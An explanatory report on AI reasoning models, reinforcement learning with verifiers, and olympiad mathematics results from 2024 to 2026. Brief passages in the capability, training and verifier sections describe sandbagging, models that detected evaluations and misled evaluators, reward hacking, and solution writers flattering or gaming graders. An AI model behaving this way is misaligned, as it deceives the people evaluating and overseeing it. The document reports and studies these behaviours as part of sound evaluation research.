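# Frontier AI models in reasoning, coding and olympiad mathematics, and what their progress implies for safety

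## What reasoning models are and how their abilities are tested

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Most are now reasoning models, which write out many steps of working before they answer. Their ability in mathematics and programming has risen fast since 2024. The best-known measure of this progress is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly world championship for school students. A Google system earned a silver-medal score on the IMO problems in 2024, and models from Google and OpenAI earned gold-medal scores in 2025. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores, according to *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, an Agence France-Presse report published by GMA Network.

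Policy documents cite the same kind of result as grounds for concern. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with advice from more than 30 countries and international organisations, lists the olympiad golds first among the year's key developments. Biological weapons and cyberattacks come further down the same list. *First key update* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025) treats gains in mathematics, coding and autonomous operation as a sign that AI governance needs more work. A geometry proof is harmless in itself, so inferring danger from a contest score requires an argument, and that argument depends on a few terms that people often confuse.

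### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely continuation of the text so far. It contains a neural network, which is made of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and these weights store everything the model learns in training.

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network over weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its prediction errors. This gives the model broad knowledge but doesn't specialize it for particular tasks. In post-training, they refine it for use, for instance with worked examples, human ratings of its answers, or rewards when an automatic check accepts a result. Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing share of the gains since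 January 2025 to post-training and to extra computing power when the model is used.

An ordinary language model starts on its answer immediately. A reasoning model first writes intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, and may need a great many of them for a hard problem. These steps are more like rough working than a finished argument. Bengio and colleagues give a riddle with a response from each type of model. The riddle describes something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it and sits dry until someone drowns it. The model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then interpreted each line to fit, explaining that a white cube looks dark in coffee. The reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues and settled on the coffee bean. It reached this correct answer even though one sentence in its chain of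 thought favoured the pencil and the candle for reasons that make little sense.

The word "reasoning" is disputed. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) uses it for an observable change in how models process information, and leaves open whether this is reasoning in any deeper sense.

An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a code editor, a terminal or a browser. The model only produces text, so developers use software called a scaffold to pass its commands to the tools, return the results and keep track of the attempt. An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, and the same model may score higher or lower with a different scaffold.

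An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People can then run it on their own machines and train it further without the developer seeing what they do. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights private, and outsiders can use the model only through the company's website or programming interface.

### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The olympiad began in Romania in 1959 with seven countries. The 2026 contest in Shanghai drew a record 666 contestants in 117 teams, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). Contestants are under 20 and not yet at university. The problems cover algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory at secondary-school level. They require little advanced knowledge but a lot of ingenuity.

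Under the IMO's *Regulations*, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two consecutive days. They may use pens, rulers and compasses, but not books, calculators or computers. Each problem is scored in whole points from 0 to 7, for a maximum total of 42. Problems 1 and 4 are usually the easiest, and problems 3 and 6 the hardest.

Full marks require a complete and correct argument, and contestants who do not solve a problem usually get almost no credit for it. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) list the six British contestants' marks on every problem, and 34 of those 36 marks are a 0, a 1 or the full 7.

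The leaders of each olympiad team mark their own students' scripts, and graders from the host organisation, known as coordinators, mark them independently. The two sides then meet to agree on a score, and disagreements can be appealed, ultimately to the jury of team leaders. Both sides use a marking scheme that the jury approves before the contest. According to Evan Chen, a coordinator who blogs as vEnhance, the coordinators draft this scheme before seeing any scripts. They try the problem themselves, work out which solutions students are likely to find, and spend most of a day on a first draft.

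The olympiad does not publish these marking schemes, so anyone who grades a model outside the official process has to find or write a substitute. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a study of how to grade model-written proofs on olympiad problems, found only one contest, a smaller American one, whose schemes could be used as examples. Language models wrote the rest, and two experts rated the results. *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* (Jackson, 2025) reported that olympiad coordinators graded Google's solutions in 2025, while three former medallists graded OpenAI's. Google's and OpenAI's scores of 35 may therefore both be right, though they rest on different evidence.

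Medals depend on how the other students do. The jury sets the boundaries each year so that gold, silver and bronze medals are in a ratio of about 1:2:3, and it needs a two-thirds vote to give medals to more than half the contestants. It did so in 2026, awarding 349 medals, 55 of them gold, according to the counts in Myers (2026), *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*. The boundaries that year were 29 points for gold, 23 for silver and 16 for bronze. The gold boundary was only 24 points in 2021 but 35 in 2025, according to the list on the prediction-market page Manifold's *What will be the cutoff for gold in IMO 2026?*. Four complete solutions alone earn 28 points, enough for gold in 2021 but only for silver in 2024. Points and problems solved are therefore better than medal colours for comparing models from different years. Models do not receive medals, so a "gold-medal score" means only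 that a model's points reached the gold boundary set for students.

### Proofs, answers and Lean

Many mathematics tests for AI require only a final answer, usually a number. The olympiad requires a proof, which is very different. For example, what is the largest whole number that divides n³ − n for every whole number n? Trying n = 2, 3 and 4 gives 6, 24 and 60, which suggests 6. The guess is correct, but three cases don't prove it for every n. A proof starts by writing n³ − n as (n − 1) × n × (n + 1), the product of three consecutive whole numbers. At least one of the three is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3, so 6 always divides the product. Since n = 2 gives exactly 6, no larger number can divide n³ − n for every n.

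A program can easily check a final answer against the known one, but this gives full credit to a lucky guess, and Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which models reached correct answers through flawed logic. A proof has to be checked step by step, which may be done by a mathematician or another model. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), on training Nvidia's Nemotron model for olympiad problems, includes the instructions for a model that grades proofs on the 0–7 scale. The grader must not accept a correct final answer or a confident tone in place of an argument. It must check the proof of every auxiliary result as strictly as the main proof, and ignore any remarks in the solution that are aimed at the grader. The last rule is there because a model also writes the solution, and it could find it easier to gain points by flattering the grader than by solving the problem.

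A third judge is Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Leonardo de Moura launched it in 2013, and a community of mathematicians maintains Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems for it. A theorem in Lean can be as short as one line:

`theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

The line names the theorem "swap" and introduces two natural numbers, a and b. The statement, that a + b equals b + a, comes after the next colon. The proof comes after `:=` and here just cites a result already in Lean's library. If the proof did not establish the statement, Lean would reject the line.

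*Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) explains that a theorem is correct if its Lean code compiles and faithfully represents the problem. The computer checks that the code compiles, but a person who understands the underlying definitions must still read the statement to check that it is faithful. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, which include no negatives, so a formula copied from a textbook may state something different in Lean. Lean also accepts the placeholder `sorry` for a missing proof, which lets the author carry on. Lean flags it, and a finished proof contains none. According to Yang-Hui He, mathematicians trust a compiled proof with a faithful statement and no `sorry` at least as much as they trust the most severe peer review.

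### Benchmarks, saturation and contamination

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. One benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, has more than 2,500 hard questions in over 100 subjects, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. Models from early 2024 answered fewer than 5% correctly, and by August 2025 the best had reached about 26%.

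A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them. For example, in a test reported by GMA Network, Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the six problems of the 2026 olympiad to four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and all four scored 42 out of 42. These scores show the models' minimum ability, but not how far each exceeds it.

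Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, and it means that a score partly measures memory. The 2025 report by Bengio and colleagues gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. An analysis found word-for-word overlap of up to 35% between models' output and the benchmark's text, against 18% for similar tasks from other coding benchmarks. The olympiad has some protection until its papers become public, because its rules call for new problems and the jury keeps them secret until the exam. A score from the week of the contest is therefore better evidence of ability than the same score from a model trained a year later.

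### Capability, propensity and risk

Capability is what a model can do, and how well, under given conditions. Propensity is what it tends to do when it has several options. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity in a given setting. Bengio and colleagues define capability and risk in much this way, and treat misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values.

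Suppose a model can find exploitable flaws in software. To measure this capability, researchers might give it a hundred programs with known flaws and count how many it finds. To measure its propensity to break into computers unasked, they would give it ordinary tasks in which breaking into a neighbouring computer is a shortcut, and count how often it does so. Suppose it breaks in once in a thousand tasks. The same capability and propensity carry very different risks depending on where the model is used. On a sealed test machine, the break-ins harm nobody. An agent with internet access that handles a million tasks a day would attempt about a thousand break-ins daily.

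In deliberate misuse, a person supplies the intention, so the relevant propensity is the model's readiness to comply. Developers can train a model to refuse, but users of an open-weight model can try to train the refusals away. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws, so people call it a dual-use capability.

One success shows that a model can do a task under the conditions of the test, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, since another prompt, a better scaffold or more computing time might have produced a success. The model may also perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Propensity, or what a model tends to do, is harder to measure than capability because a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. A few laboratory studies have already documented models that identified an evaluation and misled the evaluators.

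Risk can also change while a model's capability stays the same. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. These were meant to make harm less likely, but they did not remove the knowledge from the models.

A perfect olympiad score is evidence of capability on short, self-contained problems with known solutions. Whether it is also evidence of danger depends first on how far the skill carries over to other work. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that better mathematical reasoning also helps with checking safety-critical software, solving scientific problems and doing AI research. In the 2026 edition of their report, most of the evidence still came from mathematics and programming, and experts disagreed about how far the gains would extend beyond those fields.

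## How training on checkable answers and longer thinking produced the gains

Much of AI models' recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from training them by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check, and from letting them use far more computing power on each problem.

OpenAI showed both effects in September 2024 with o1, the first widely known reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1's accuracy on the AIME rose steadily with more training and with more time spent on each problem. The AIME is an American school contest of 15 problems with numerical answers. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 AIME problems on average, and o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. OpenAI gave few details of the training. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its method in 2025, and its experimental model R1-Zero shows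 the method in its simplest form.

### How the training works

The method is reinforcement learning on checkable answers: a model attempts problems and earns a reward when an automatic check accepts the result. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, applied it to a pre-trained model without first showing it any worked examples of reasoning. Each training step had four parts:

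1. The model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, with a chain of thought and a final answer in each attempt.
2. A program scored every attempt. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the known one, and in programming it ran the code on a set of test cases. Attempts also earned a reward for following the required format.
3. The training algorithm compared each attempt's reward with the average for the 16 attempts at the same question.
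4. The algorithm adjusted the model's weights to make the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less probable.

The comparison gives each attempt a number called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and a wrong one has −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. If only one attempt were right, its advantage would be about +3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect on the model.

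If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that some later versions of the method therefore drop questions with no correct attempts. The most useful questions are those the model solves sometimes but not always.

The algorithm also limits how far one step can change the model, and it penalizes the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself. It doesn't judge the reasoning, so an attempt that reaches the right answer by luck gets the same +1.73 as a sound one. Over many questions, though, it strengthens habits more if they lead to right answers more often. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its attempts grew longer, and it began to recheck its work and try other approaches without being shown how. Its chains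 of thought were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added worked examples and a reward for keeping to one language.

### More computing on each problem

Test-time compute is the computing done while a model works on a problem, not during training. A model can use it to write a longer chain of thought, make many attempts, or revise an attempt after criticism.

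A model that rarely solves a problem can still be likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 5% and k = 64, this is about 96%. The formula overestimates this chance when applied to real models, because attempts by the same model tend to fail in the same way. If p is zero, more attempts don't help.

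Someone or something must also pick out the successful attempt. For problems with short answers, the system can take the most common answer. Doing this with 64 attempts raised o1's AIME score from 74% to 83%, and using a trained scoring program to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. Taking the most common answer doesn't work for proofs, because two correct proofs rarely match word for word. Choosing among proofs requires a verifier, a program or model that judges whether a solution is correct.

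A verifier that seems accurate may still not be good enough. If 50 of 1,000 attempts are right, a verifier that accepts every right attempt and 5% of the wrong ones accepts 50 right and about 48 wrong, so only about half of the accepted attempts are right. Making more attempts doesn't change that proportion, but accepting only 1% of wrong attempts would raise it to 84%. With the original verifier, the proportion falls to 17% on a harder problem where just 1% of attempts are right, so harder problems require stricter verifiers.

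*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that tests that accept wrong solutions limit the gains from repeated attempts. The researchers had models write many solutions to short programming exercises, then ran those that passed the standard tests on a much larger set of hidden tests. Among these solutions, the ones from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers penalized wrong solutions, the best number of attempts was often below 10. A proof checker such as Lean does not accept invalid proofs, so extra attempts can only help.

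### Training a model to check proofs

A model can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic scores for final answers with human scores for whole solutions. The automatic scores were higher, and the gap persisted as the number of attempts grew. Right answers with wrong reasoning were more common on harder benchmarks.

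*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) replaced the answer check with a verifier, a model that grades proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors or 0 for fatal ones, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its scores came to theirs. But it could still earn that reward by giving a bad proof the correct low score while citing errors that did not exist. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained another model to check whether the cited errors were real, and made the verifier's reward depend on the result.

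The verifier's scores then served as the reward for a model that writes proofs. About a quarter of that model's reward depended on how accurately it assessed its own work, which encouraged it to find and repair errors before finishing. For the hardest problems, the system wrote 64 proofs, checked each 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a North American university contest, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Experts confirmed the grades.

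### Nvidia's system at the 2026 olympiad

The chipmaker Nvidia built on this design for its entry in the 2026 IMO. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* describes the whole process, including the computing used. The system wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language, without Lean, other tools or internet access.

The company trained two specialist models from its general model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. The first learned from 414,890 examples, which a DeepSeek model produced by writing, revising and grading proofs of nearly 16,000 problems. More than half were examples of checking proofs. The second learned by reinforcement learning, and its reward for each proof was a grade given by a model. It trained on 9,597 problems that Nemotron had solved in one to three out of four attempts, which excluded problems that were too easy or too hard.

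During the contest, the system worked on each problem as follows:

1. The general model and the two specialists wrote 384 proofs. Each model made 16 attempts with each of eight prompts, which suggested different strategies, such as searching for counterexamples.
2. Each specialist judged every proof eight times. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments rated it complete and correct.
3. If no proof passed, the system took up to 16 of the best and attached the verifiers' criticisms. Each of the three models then wrote four revisions of each proof, for up to 192 revisions in a round. The search could last eight rounds.
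4. The system kept up to three finalists. The three models gave each finalist 48 grades on the olympiad's 0–7 scale, and the system submitted the proof with the highest average.

The table shows the official points and the computing used until each submitted proof became available. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI models.

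| Problem | Points out of 7 | Search round | Tokens | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 5.6 million | 12 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 227 million | 479 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 106 million | 241 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 20 million | 43 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 36 million | 77 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 312 million | 613 |
| Total | 30 | | 707 million | 1,464 |

Official IMO graders awarded the 30 points, one more than needed for gold. The searches continued after finding these proofs, until the end of the round or the deadline. In total, they used 2.31 billion tokens and about 4,800 GPU-hours.

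Using several models mattered more than increasing the number of attempts. In tests on 30 other problems, Nvidia doubled one specialist's first attempts from 128 to 256, and the total score for the best proofs rose only from 135 to 139 out of 210. Adding 64 attempts by the other specialist, which took about the same amount of compute, raised the total to 159.

### What the verifiers missed

The verifiers overrated the proofs for Problems 3 and 6. At the deadline, Nvidia's models gave the six submissions about 32 points in total, while the official graders gave 30, and the whole difference came from these two problems. A separate panel of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic later graded the proofs and also gave them about 32. The error was small, but models from four companies shared it, so grading by another company's model is not a fully independent check.

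The rule requiring 16 unanimous judgments was more reliable than the scores. All four proofs that passed it during the contest earned full marks. The proofs for Problems 3 and 6 did not pass, and the system submitted them only because it had no better ones.

Nvidia also tested the rule on 300 proofs from its development problems. It accepted 1.1% of the wrong proofs and rejected 81% of the right ones. Accepting proofs with 14 favourable judgments out of 16 would have raised the share of wrong proofs accepted to 17%. The system can work despite rejecting so many right proofs because it has hundreds of attempts and can still revise the proofs it rejects. The true rate of wrong acceptances may be higher than 1.1%, however, since the reference grades came from the same jury that overrated Problems 3 and 6. One accepted proof was worthless because it relied on an invalid argument about rearranging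 columns, yet all three Nvidia models had given it full marks in every judgment.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on olympiad-level proofs that human experts had graded. A model's score was the average of the share of correct proofs it accepted and the share of incorrect proofs it rejected, and scores ranged from about 77% to 88%. The wording of the instructions also affected scores, and one strict prompt lowered GPT-5.2's by 27%. When a model missed an error, it had often repeated the faulty step as if it were valid, or filled in a missing argument without flagging the gap.

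*QED* (2026) reports a better result. A verifier based on GPT-5.5 accepted 17 of 214 proofs for research problems, and specialists confirmed all 17. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if 16% of the proofs the verifier accepts were wrong, there would be about a one-in-20 chance that all 17 were correct.

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) describes an internal version of Gemini Deep Think, Google's reasoning model for hard problems. This version explores several lines of proof at once and puts its output through a long series of automatic checks. Human experts also check the results.

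### How cheap medal-level results have become

Nvidia's reinforcement learning used more than 1,000 processors. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) used 64, plus another 32 to run the model that graded proofs. Their model, SU-01, has 30 billion parameters (weights), while Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion.

They started with an existing reasoning model and trained it on 338,000 worked examples. They then ran only 200 steps of reinforcement learning, 96 with checks on final answers and 104 with grades for whole proofs. They simplified the advantage to the reward minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. The table gives the model's scores after each stage, in percent.

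| Stage | Final answers | Easier proofs | Harder proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.2 | 33.8 | 6.2 |
| Worked examples | 59.8 | 57.6 | 14.8 |
| Rewards for final answers | 77.2 | 76.7 | 25.2 |
| Rewards for whole proofs | 77.5 | 77.1 | 38.1 |
| Extra test-time compute | not given | 91.0 | 49.5 |

Rewarding final answers that a program could check also improved the proofs, which the program did not check. On the easier problems, the gain was 19 percentage points. On the harder problems, rewarding whole proofs and using more test-time compute added as much, or nearly as much, as the earlier stages combined.

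On the 2025 IMO problems, SU-01 scored 21 points with single attempts, according to an automatic grader. With repeated checking and revision, it scored 35, that year's cutoff for gold. Human experts graded those solutions, but not through the official process. SU-01's low cost also depends partly on larger DeepSeek models, which wrote the worked examples and graded the proofs during training.

*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold built around commercially available models, without any further training. The scaffold targets a failure the paper calls a cognitive well, in which a model that keeps revising a proof to satisfy a grader ends up with a wrong proof that the grader accepts. In one earlier system, the internal grader gave perfect marks five times to solutions for 28 of 30 problems, and most of those solutions were completely wrong.

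Their remedy is to find a claim that the proof depends on but doesn't establish, and to state it as a separate problem. One fresh copy of the model tries to prove the claim, and another tries to prove its opposite. Neither has access to the original proof, so its persuasive wording cannot influence them. If the opposite is true, the system passes this result to the solver, which can then abandon the approach. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full system scored 55% on 30 hard olympiad-style problems. Without this step it scored 34%, even with ample computing power.

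With the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system scored 87.6% at an average cost of about $9 a problem. Dang and colleagues estimate that DeepSeekMath-V2 cost up to $3,000 a problem and scored 61.9%. The scores are not strictly comparable, because the two systems use different underlying models and an automatic grader gave the 87.6% score. Human graders gave two runs with earlier Gemini models scores close to the automatic ones.

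### Why mathematics and code improved fastest

R1-Zero's training required more than five million graded attempts, far too many for people to mark. Mathematics and programming had an early advantage because software can easily mark the answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that the same approach works for some image tasks, such as reading text or counting objects, because these also have definite answers.

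The check also has to be fast. Testing changes to large software projects took so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on that kind of work, and R1 was not much better at it than the company's earlier model.

Writing can't be checked against a single correct answer. In OpenAI's 2024 comparison, human judges strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. To score R1's general answers, Guo and colleagues used a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two responses is better. The training stage that included this reward raised R1's score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests, from 62% to 88%. The team used the reward model only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers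 did not intend.

A newer approach divides quality into a list of specific requirements, called a rubric. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) applies it to web applications. Some requirements cover the page when it loads, such as its default content, and others cover what happens next, such as whether a panel opens after a click. Many different designs can satisfy the same list. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites an experiment in which rubrics and automatic checks together worked better than either alone. Rubrics narrow the judge's task, but the judge is often still a model. *Open Rubric System* (2026) warns that models can exploit criterion-by-criterion scores, and proposes comparing pairs of responses instead.

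Skills learned from checkable problems might also carry over to other fields without any new reward. SU-01 offers a partial test, since its reinforcement learning covered only mathematics and physics. On olympiad-style science questions, its chemistry score rose from the starting model's 57.5% to 69.4%, but its biology score fell from 27.5% to 25.0%. On research-style questions, biology rose from 0% to 15% and chemistry stayed at 10%. The worked examples used in training had included other sciences, so the gains may not come from reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues see strong transfer in these results, but the scores are too uneven to show that the training improves scientific reasoning in general.

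## Olympiad results from 2024 to 2026

The best AI score at the International Mathematical Olympiad rose from 28 points out of 42 in 2024 to 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026. The systems had different tools, time limits and graders, which affects how comparable the scores are.

### 2024: Lean proofs and a geometry engine

In 2024 Google DeepMind tried the olympiad problems with two systems. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four problems and scored 28 points, one point short of a gold medal.

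Training AlphaProof required many problems stated in Lean, but most olympiad-style problems are written only in ordinary language. Google DeepMind (2024) therefore trained a version of its Gemini model to translate them. Over several weeks, AlphaProof attempted millions of the translated problems, proposing possible solutions and searching through sequences of Lean steps to prove or disprove each one. Both proofs and disproofs verified by Lean went back into training, since disproving a false statement also produces a correct argument to learn from. This training helped the system with harder problems.

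AlphaProof continued training during the contest. It generated variations of the contest problems, proved or disproved them, and learned from the results while it searched for proofs of the original problems.

AlphaGeometry 2 paired a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that applies fixed rules of geometry to derive new facts from known ones. When the engine can't finish a proof because the figure lacks a necessary point or line, the language model generates one to add, and the engine runs again. For example, suppose a triangle ABC has equal sides AB and AC, and the goal is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. Drawing a line from A to the midpoint D of BC splits the figure into triangles ABD and ACD. Their three sides match, so the triangles are congruent and the two angles are equal.

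The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers graded the solutions under the olympiad's rules. But the conditions were much easier than a contestant's. Experts first translated the problems into formal languages by hand, and the computation took two to three days (Google DeepMind, 2025), while students have nine hours in total. Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging.

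### 2025: proofs in ordinary language

A year later, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model read the official problem statements and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Both worked within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours per session. Each earned full marks on Problems 1 to 5 and nothing on Problem 6, for a total of 35 points.

Problem 6 was again in combinatorics. Contestants had to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and column. Students also struggled with it, and only six of the 630 contestants solved it completely, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

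Deep Think explored several possible solutions at once and combined them before answering. Google also said in its announcement, quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025), that it gave the model high-quality solutions to other problems and general hints on approaching olympiad questions. OpenAI disclosed less, but its researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), said that the model had followed the same rules as the students, without tools or internet access.

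Other companies still used Lean. The start-up Harmonic posted formal proofs for five of the problems, and ByteDance's system solved four. Commercially available models did worse when people simply gave them the problems. Five of them produced no completely correct solutions in a test by the evaluation group MathArena, the mathematician Emily Riehl writes in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* (2025). But Huang and Yang, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, reached a gold-level score with such models by having them repeatedly check and revise their own proofs.

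The scores may also be weaker evidence of progress than the medals suggest. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that Problem 6 was much harder than anything a system had solved. The contest therefore had no problem near the limit of the models' ability.

### The dispute over OpenAI's score

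OpenAI announced its result on 19 July 2025, two days before Google. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that only Google had officially entered. OpenAI had declined to take part in the official process, according to the newsletter The Sizzle, and relied on three former medallists to grade its proofs.

Part of the dispute was about courtesy. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the olympiad's board had asked companies not to announce results until independent experts had verified them and the students had received due recognition. OpenAI's Noam Brown replied that the company had spoken with a board member before publishing, and OpenAI said it had permission to announce on the Saturday.

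The more serious question was whether outsiders could grade the proofs properly. In a Lean forum discussion in June, before the contest, Myers argued that a fair comparison with students requires the olympiad's own unpublished marking schemes (Myers and Buzzard, 2025). Developers who wanted an independent assessment should therefore have arranged for olympiad coordinators to mark their models' work.

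In *IMO 2025*, sragavan99 (2025), a grader at the contest, called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best". The post argues that asking a few coordinators for their opinion is very different from submitting work through channels that all the officials endorse, and calls for an arbiter outside the companies to set public rules for such tests. But the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, publicly confirmed Google's score of 35 and said that graders found most of its solutions easy to follow.

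The secret marking scheme matters most for incomplete proofs, because it determines how many points to award for partial progress and how many to deduct for a gap. A complete proof should earn 7 points under any reasonable scheme. Both companies claimed five complete proofs and no partial credit, which left little room for differences in marking. But the gold boundary that year was 35, so losing one point would have lowered either score to silver.

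A grader can check a proof without knowing how the model produced it. Dolinar said the olympiad could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used and whether people helped, or confirm that the results could be reproduced.

### 2026: perfect scores

At the 2026 olympiad, companies could again have their models' solutions officially graded. They received the problems after the students had sat the exam and had to submit solutions within a set time, according to AFP. Xiaohongshu (RedNote) said it submitted solutions from its model dots-note-3.0 to the organisers for grading, and that the model earned 42 points without human intervention. Nvidia, which also entered, confirmed that official graders marked AI submissions that year.

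According to DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026), RedNote achieved its score with a separate branch of its model, run inside an internal scaffold. The system generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. People who download the published model should not expect the same performance from it alone.

Huawei announced that its assistant Celia (Xiaoyi in Chinese) scored 42 points, but AFP's report does not name a grader, so the score is weaker evidence than RedNote's. *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score*, on the technology news site 0dev, describes Celia as an agent system that uses Huawei's openPangu 2.0 Pro model.

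Anthropic described its test in more detail, though it did not use the official route. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model wrote four separate proofs for each problem without tools or a scaffold. Each proof had a limit of 256,000 tokens. For one of the 24 proofs, the model ran out of tokens, so Anthropic repeated the attempt with a lower setting for how long the model thinks.

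A model wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and Anthropic checked it against published solutions. Three other models then judged every proof, and Anthropic counted a proof as correct only if all three accepted it. They accepted all 24 proofs. Human experts graded one proof per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each 7 points. These six human-graded proofs are the strongest part of this evidence, because two of the three model judges were Anthropic's own and model judges can share blind spots.

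The start-up Axiom Math avoids most of the grading problem by writing proofs in Lean. Its system, AxiomProver, takes a problem in ordinary language, translates it into Lean and searches for a proof, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Automating the translation, which people did for AlphaProof in 2024, saves work, but a person must still check the formal statement. Axiom's entry in the investor Deedy Das's test of four models scored 42 on the 2026 olympiad. An earlier result is better documented. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports Lean proofs for all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, eight of them within the exam time.

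The table summarizes the main olympiad results.

| Year | System | Score | Grader | Time and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Gowers and Myers | Two to three days; Lean, geometry engine, human translation |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | Olympiad coordinators | 4.5 hours per session; ordinary language |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | Three former medallists | 4.5 hours per session; no tools |
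| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 in RedNote's scaffold | 42 | Olympiad organisers, according to RedNote | Official time limit; tools for checking proofs |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 42 | Unknown | Agent system; time unknown |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 42 | Three models; human experts for six of 24 proofs | Up to 256,000 tokens per proof; no tools |
| 2026 | Axiom Math's system | 42 | Unknown (Das's test) | Time unknown; AxiomProver uses Lean |

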